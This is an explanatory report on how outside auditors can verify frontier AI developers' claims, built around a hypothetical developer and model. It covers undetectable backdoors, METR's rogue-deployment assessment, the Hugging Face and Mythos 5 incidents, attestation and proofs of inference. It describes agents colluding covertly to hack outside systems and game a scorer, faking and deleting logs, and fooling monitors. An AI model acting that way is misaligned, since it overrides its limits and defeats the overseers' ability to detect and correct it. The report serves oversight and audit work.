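Another version of the backdoor remains hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose hidden layer uses random numbers that the developer draws before training. A dishonest developer draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, then trains the model in the normal way on unaltered data. Anyone who knows the pattern can work out how to change an input to get the answer they want. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

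*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, while a frontier model has many layers and training changes their weights. The proof therefore does not apply to Heron. Later researchers extended the result to arbitrary networks, including language models, but only by using a form of cryptography that is still impractical. Newer work is closing the gap between theory and practice in other ways. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the idea to existing image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that more computing power would not help an auditor find. None of this work demonstrates an undetectable backdoor in a frontier language model, but it does mean that finding no backdoor in the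 weights cannot prove that none exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret change, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the change is and the developer has not prepared for the noise. An outside party could also supply the random numbers for training, or check how the developer generated them. For that, an auditor would need evidence from training, which the finished weights do not provide.

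## What can records, staff and internal systems show that the model cannot?

A model's weights are the end product of training. They contain no record of how the developer trained the model, who uses it inside the company, which software monitors it, or what staff did when something went wrong. Even if Tarn handed over every file that makes up Heron, the auditor would still have to rely on Tarn's own account of these things.

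### Claims about the company

| What Tarn claims | Why Heron's weights can't settle it | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training never penalised Heron for writing down a bad plan | Different rewards can produce models that behave alike | The code that graded Heron's outputs, and transcripts saved during training |
| Staff use Heron only for routine programming | The file is the same whoever runs it | Usage logs, lists of permissions, and the date when staff first got the model |
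| Monitors check everything Heron does inside Tarn | Monitors are separate programs | A list of every place where Heron runs, set against a list of where the monitors run |
| Tarn found and contained every serious incident | Running a model leaves no trace in its weights | Transcripts, network logs, and messages that staff exchanged at the time |

Companies do make such mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had often exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also once let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored.

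The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in filter coverage that lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, to April 2026. An auditor who tested the public product during that time could have found the filters working. Anthropic describes its monitoring of internal use in a detailed appendix to the August report, but logs of where the monitors ran would be stronger evidence than a description of how they should work.

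### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses companies instead of single models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which also drew on a separate exercise where an embedded red team looked for weaknesses at Anthropic.

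METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful things agents could do, and motive is whether they might try. An auditor can study means by testing a model, and motive partly by reading its reasoning. Opportunity is whether an attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. That depends on its monitoring and security, so testing the model alone cannot establish it.

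METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected this to change substantially within months. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) wrote that its deep access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

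The companies could influence the public report even though they had no right to approve it. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, up until it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the overall assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them.

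### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

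METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting. It was fairly light, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

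In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to automated research with far more evidence, drawing on the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

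*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with all of this, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number.

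Records of unreleased models also make a lasting acceleration in AI progress more plausible. Public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). In METR's main analysis, according to Brinsa, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

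METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it learned about them from records and interviews. Most of its team judged that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The reason is believable, and METR could at least disclose where the redactions mattered. But METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have read it differently.

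The October and November reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the extra access made. In both cases, the withheld material gave METR more reason for concern than the public report alone would have, but METR still agreed that the risk was low.

### What staff can add

Employees can explain things that logs don't record. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that AI had made them willing to try many more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. METR disagreed and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026.

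Staff impressions can also be misleading. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if that figure is right, the company's overall progress could have sped up much less. If 55% of a project's time goes to work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other 45% to waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

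Auditors can ask for written answers as well. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" for METR. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR still had to trust OpenAI to answer truthfully, but an auditor can later compare a specific written answer with the logs.

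Criticism that staff write for colleagues may be more candid than answers prepared for an outsider. When METR reviewed a 2025 report on sabotage risk, it received an unredacted draft of the critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Interviews are less useful if employees fear the consequences of speaking openly.

### The incident that Anthropic missed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. These were separate from the incident during AISI's tests.

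Nobody could have found the cause of the incidents in Claude's weights. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the open internet, although the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

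Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the incidents so that it could disclose them quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August, before METR's investigation had found anything, because gathering material to share with METR made them look at the company's records again. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

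Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much stronger evidence than the July search provided, but it doesn't show that the new method catches nearly everything. A method with only a 50% chance of catching each serious incident would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about those four before it began the wider search. AI reviewers can also be misled by the text they review. When Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

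Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributed the incidents to two problems with the models' alignment. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers needed the transcript to run this experiment, but they could not have learned this from the transcript alone.

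Anthropic searched models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, meaning its tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no single cause. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging them. Training with more alignment exercises reduced the problem. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

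### Six days at OpenAI

The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relied almost entirely on records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that OpenAI had agreed they could examine:

1. Which models took part?
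2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

The investigators could not query the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had created and about 1,300 transcripts containing raw chains of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

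This was enough to reconstruct most of what had happened. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack.

The agents' reasoning also revealed a motive. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks of which an estimated 30–40% were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they hoped data stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it because they thought doing so would help the group.

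Questioning a single copy of the model would probably not have revealed any of this. The attack arose from impossible tasks, a shared package store and hundreds of agents running at once. An investigator with only the weights would have had to think of recreating all three conditions.

But transcripts show only what the agents did in the situation they were in. To find out whether they would have behaved worse in a different situation, somebody would have to run the model again, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The agreed questions excluded both this and how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why these agents followed each other's requests. The investigators could not pursue this lead, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model.

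The questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's report examines why its safeguards failed, and the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, so the account of how OpenAI handled the incident comes from OpenAI and advisers it engaged.

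### Missing, selected and altered records

An auditor who receives records from a company needs to know how the company chose them. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. That search overrepresented attackers, so the sample could not show how common attacking was. On a later visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, and they revised their report substantially.

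Wijk and colleagues then checked the board's messages against the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the collection covered a little over 90% of what agents had done on the board. The check would also make it harder for a company to remove an embarrassing transcript, because it would have to remove the matching messages too.

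The agents had tampered with some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked commands or results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, though they could not rule out subtler ones. Some agents also tried to delete logs inside their working environments. This did not affect the transcripts OpenAI collected, which is a good reason to store logs where the model can't reach them.

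The biggest practical problem was the amount of text, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each transcript were 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours per transcript and 65 working years for all 1,300. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which took about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI.

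Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators never caught it lying about the evidence, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company would not have been among the attackers, but using one might have meant sending that company OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

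## How can deep access be given safely, and how does the auditor know it is the right model?

Tarn has reasons to refuse the kinds of access that an auditor would find most useful. A thief who copied Heron's weights could run the model without any of Tarn's filters. A competitor could learn from Tarn's training methods, and Tarn's logs contain customers' private conversations. The auditor, in turn, worries that the weights Tarn opens for inspection may not be the ones its customers use. The usual ways of preventing leaks make this harder to rule out, because they keep everything on Tarn's own machines.

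| Access | What could leak |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies, which a competitor could use to train a copy by distillation |
| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, which have already revealed some models' widths |
| White-box | The weights, or enough internal values to reconstruct them |
| Outside-the-box | Training methods, security arrangements and personal data |

### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

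Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access. The auditor writes a program that trains a probe, follows gradients or fine-tunes Heron. Tarn's servers run it and return the results, but the auditor can't copy the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early and limited example, since customers could train the model without holding its weights.

Such a program is hard to write for a model the auditor can't examine. One proposal, a "flexible query API", gives the auditor unrestricted use of a mock model and mock data. The auditor develops the tests on those, then submits them to run on the real model.

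Withholding the weight file doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret. A network multiplies activations by weights, so if the auditor's program returned an activation of 2 and a product of 0.06, the auditor could divide to get the weight, 0.03. An auditor could also recover a whole matrix, because each number that comes out of one of Heron's weight matrices is a weighted sum of the numbers that went in. If 16,384 numbers go in, recording the inputs and outputs for about 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words, would in principle give the auditor enough equations to solve for every weight in that matrix. Casper and colleagues still think a developer could hand over a small subset of the weights with little risk, and they want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects that a request would leak too much.

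Tarn can also limit how much data leaves its servers. A thief limited to one gigabyte a day would need more than two years to copy Heron's 800 gigabytes of weights. Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. They point out that a company can't easily cap the text it sends to customers. Inference servers now generate about a terabyte of text a day, and a thief could hide stolen weights in it. The researchers propose checking this text with the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. Someone who knows the seed can tell whether the model would have produced the tokens that were sent.

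An auditor sends out far less text than that, but activations take up much more space. One layer with a width of 16,384 produces about 33 kilobytes per token, so the activations for a million tokens would use up a one-gigabyte daily allowance for 33 days. The auditor would therefore have to train the probe on Tarn's servers and take away only the scores.

### Secure rooms, laptops and contracts

Remote access is slow for an auditor who finds something odd and wants to run many follow-up tests quickly. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers host auditors on site, in a secure research environment with direct access to the weights. They cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

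A laptop that Tarn issues and manages is a compromise for reading documents and transcripts. The auditor can work off-site, while Tarn can block copying and record which files the auditor opens. But the record also shows Tarn what the auditor suspects.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise or analyse the material for the auditor. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes when it read transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators, so the auditor would still need to check some of the originals.

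Auditors will remember what they have seen, so developers also need contracts. Casper and colleagues describe how financial auditing firms train their staff in confidentiality and bind them with non-disclosure clauses, while each engagement has its own terms about what the auditor may reveal. American law also requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish those who profit from what they learn. AI auditors have no equivalent regime, and Casper and colleagues doubt that a developer alone could enforce its rules on outsiders as firmly as on employees. But they argue that employees may be the greater risk to trade secrets, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

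Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers, testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. These precedents make it hard to justify refusing deep access outright.

### Following one model from the audit to the customer

Under these safeguards, the auditor works in Tarn's building or on Tarn's servers, with a file that Tarn says is Heron. Statistical tests on outputs can't settle whether it is, so the auditor needs another way to check that the file is the model used in the product.

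The link is a cryptographic hash, a short code (often 64 characters) that software computes from a file. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights either, so Tarn can publish the hash safely.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype built around such hashes. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area inside a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. When the TEE starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key stored in the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hash with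 that of the published software.

Applied to Heron, the protocol would work like this.

1. Tarn publishes the hash of Heron's weights in a public log.
2. The auditor and Tarn each check the attestation of a TEE. Tarn then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and scoring code.
3. The TEE decrypts everything, hashes the weights and runs the test. It signs a statement that the model with this hash got this score on this test, and the statement goes into the log.
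4. To serve customers, Tarn loads the weights into another TEE, which hashes them again and stops if the hash differs from the audited one.
5. With each reply, the customer gets a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model's hash and the audit score.

Tarn can't train Heron on the questions or prepare special answers because it never sees them, and the auditor doesn't see the weights. But every part of the process is necessary.

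| What is missing | What Tarn could do |
|---|---|
| The public log | Show the auditor one hash and customers another, so that each sees a consistent story |
| A hash in the audit result | Test a safer model and publish its score as Heron's |
| Attestation of the audit software | Use altered software that prints Heron's hash and a score that Tarn chose |
| Attestation while serving customers | Pass the audit with Heron, then serve a cheaper or later version |

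The protocol suits a fixed test better than an open investigation because the audit code returns a single combined result. This limits what can leak, but the auditor can't read a strange reply and follow it up.

### What trusted hardware costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, in a TEE that ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic content.

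| | TEE | Same model, ordinary processor | Uncompressed model, graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as running it on the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the chip with an ordinary processor outside a TEE. At the measured rates, a test of 10,000 questions averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost $580 and occupy one machine for 63 days in the TEE, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using graphics chips with built-in TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

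The table also shows a problem with provenance. Compressing a model changes its hash, so the protocol allows an extra step in which a TEE makes the compressed copy itself and signs a statement linking the two hashes. This lets a developer audit the small version and serve the large one. But the statement proves only where the copy came from, not that it performs as well as the original. The compressed model scored seven points lower on MMLU, although having less room for text may explain part of the gap. An auditor who found that a compressed Heron couldn't write attack code would therefore learn little about whether the full model could.

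Model size is another obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a TEE could not yet span several graphics chips. Heron is 800 gigabytes, so it would need at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Companies use attestation in production. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a page by the technology company noze, describes Google's Private AI Compute, which checks each machine's attestation against internal reference values. This helps Google keep rogue machines out of its own system, but an outside auditor would need to know the reference values too.

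Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have found ways to break the protection of several such systems, and noze notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chip protects against. Repeating the audit on hardware from several makers makes it less likely that one faulty design will produce a false result. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one system would expose the weights and the questions.

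### Proofs that don't depend on the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one for Heron, Tarn would need a published commitment, a value that, like a hash, fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Tarn would then prove that the model with those weights gives a particular reply to a particular prompt. Anyone with the commitment could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. The method turns the model's whole calculation into equations and checks random combinations of them, so a false step anywhere would almost certainly be detected.

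*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to benchmark results. A developer proves that the model produced each answer in a test and publishes the proofs with the score. If the proofs include the answers, outsiders can reanalyse those answers, for example to compare accuracy across groups of people, but a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead prove only the overall score, but this could hide the kind of accuracy gap between groups that *Gender Shades* found.

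The difficulty has always been the computation. In the table below, the figure for zkLLM, a 2024 system, comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
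| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 6.5 minutes | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 19 MB | 17–21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

FlashProve is the first of these to reach a model with as many parameters as Heron. Anthropic and several academic collaborators announced it in November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, using 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Most of those tokens are from the prompt. The 59-second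 figure for a single new token comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a rival method.

Proofs for 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one chip about 26 hours and fill 188 gigabytes, which is practical for an audit. However, Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that by default a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the most likely next one. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a page of attack code. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that most chatbots use to choose tokens, and if the provider cuts a reply short, it accepts the reply as complete.

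Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply, as well as the random choices and the point where the reply stops. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for open models, where a customer wants to know whether a hosting company is running the advertised model.

Methods that need less computation also have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and later reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes six milliseconds, but each check covers only a small part of the calculation and discloses some of the weights. In *Maverick*, the customer's computer checks the server's multiplications, so the server does no extra work. But a customer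 who receives the results of those multiplications could in principle solve for the weights, so this method too seems better suited to open models.

### Proving a sample

Even with FlashProve, proving every reply would make Heron about 70 times as expensive to run. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer at once and prove a reply later, only if someone challenges it. If Tarn had to prove one reply in 1,000, its computing costs would rise by about 7%.

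This is a powerful check if the auditor picks the replies at random. Suppose Tarn secretly sends a share r of requests to another model. Each challenge has a chance r of landing on a false reply, which Tarn cannot prove, so n challenges catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a tenth of requests go to another model, 30 challenges give a 96% chance of catching Tarn. In the earlier example, the auditor needed about 4,900 answers to detect the same substitution by measuring how often replies contained a list. If only 1% of requests went to another model, about 300 challenges would be enough.

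Tarn must finalize its record of each reply before it knows which replies the auditor will challenge. The auditor must also draw the replies from real customers' traffic. Otherwise, Tarn could run the genuine Heron only for the auditor's account and give valid proofs for those replies.

These proofs also cover a slightly different model. A proof needs a calculation that always gives exactly the same result, but rounding differences prevent this in ordinary inference. Both systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The most likely token in FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent and occurred at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. Tarn would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers,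 or the auditor would have to accept inexact matches, which would leave room for cheating. The loss in quality may be acceptable, since Solberg reports that Sable's version scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU for two newer models.

Song (2026) aims to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by proving replies from closed models as companies already serve them, including the hidden prompt and the limit on reasoning. So far, a complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds.

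The software also needs scrutiny. FlashProve's developers verified the protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but according to Pogorelec they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A bug in the verifier could cause it to accept a false reply. Nobody has formally checked the prover, and while a bug there should not fool a sound verifier, it could expose Tarn's weights.

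FlashProve has closed much of the gap in model size, though Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters to process each token. The gap in text length is wider. FlashProve's proofs cover 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, and Sable's cover up to 16,384, but many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens.

### What no proof covers

South and colleagues write that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the auditor gives Heron too little time or a badly worded prompt, the proof will confirm a misleading score. Proving that the audited and served models are identical also doesn't help if Heron behaves better when it recognises a test.

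A hash of the weights also does not cover the rest of the product, so it could not distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5. The attestation would have to include the system prompt, filters and router too, and Tarn would need a new attestation whenever it changed any of them.

The hash also doesn't show how Tarn made the weights. Researchers have begun to prove facts about training, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested its method only on models with at most 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the computation for 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and training uses trillions of tokens.

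No proof about Heron can show that Tarn has no other models. No customer ever used the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a perfect chain of hashes for every OpenAI product would not have revealed it. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would have to account for what all of the company's chips are doing. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches how rival states might check each other's data centres in this way, but it is a working draft in which Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes.

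## What access do outside auditors get today?

Until the autumn of 2026, outside auditors usually got some time with a frontier model shortly before its release. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let small teams of outsiders into their offices. The companies set most of the terms, because few laws require developers to let outsiders in.

### Testing before release

Developers often gave outside evaluators the final checkpoint just before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then, the developer's own staff might have been using the model for some time. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development and mostly involved a model OpenAI never meant to release.

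A pre-release test may not produce a formal assessment. In February 2026, Apollo Research examined a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give one.

Evaluators got more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some organisations, the raw chain of thought. For its open-weight release, gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations had the equipment to run this experiment. Outside reviewers instead spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

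The contracts restricted evaluators more than the limits on access did. OpenAI reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts it published, confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. An evaluator therefore needed permission even to describe the conditions it had worked under. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

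### The September pledges and the Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12.

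Neither company was following an established definition of "employee-like". An engineer at Tarn can typically search the code, read internal discussions and ask a colleague why a test failed, without getting approval for each step. If an auditor has to request every document, Tarn learns what the auditor suspects and can refuse the requests. So the phrase suggests that an auditor can follow up leads freely, as well as see a certain amount of material.

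Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but, as Gyges points out, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The same is true of OpenAI and its evaluators.

On September 29, six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was skeptical and summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves".

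The Accord appears to commit companies to less than the September pledges did. Anthropic describes it as a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without giving them access close to an employee's. This difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the Accord.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR is a non-profit that has long had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models.

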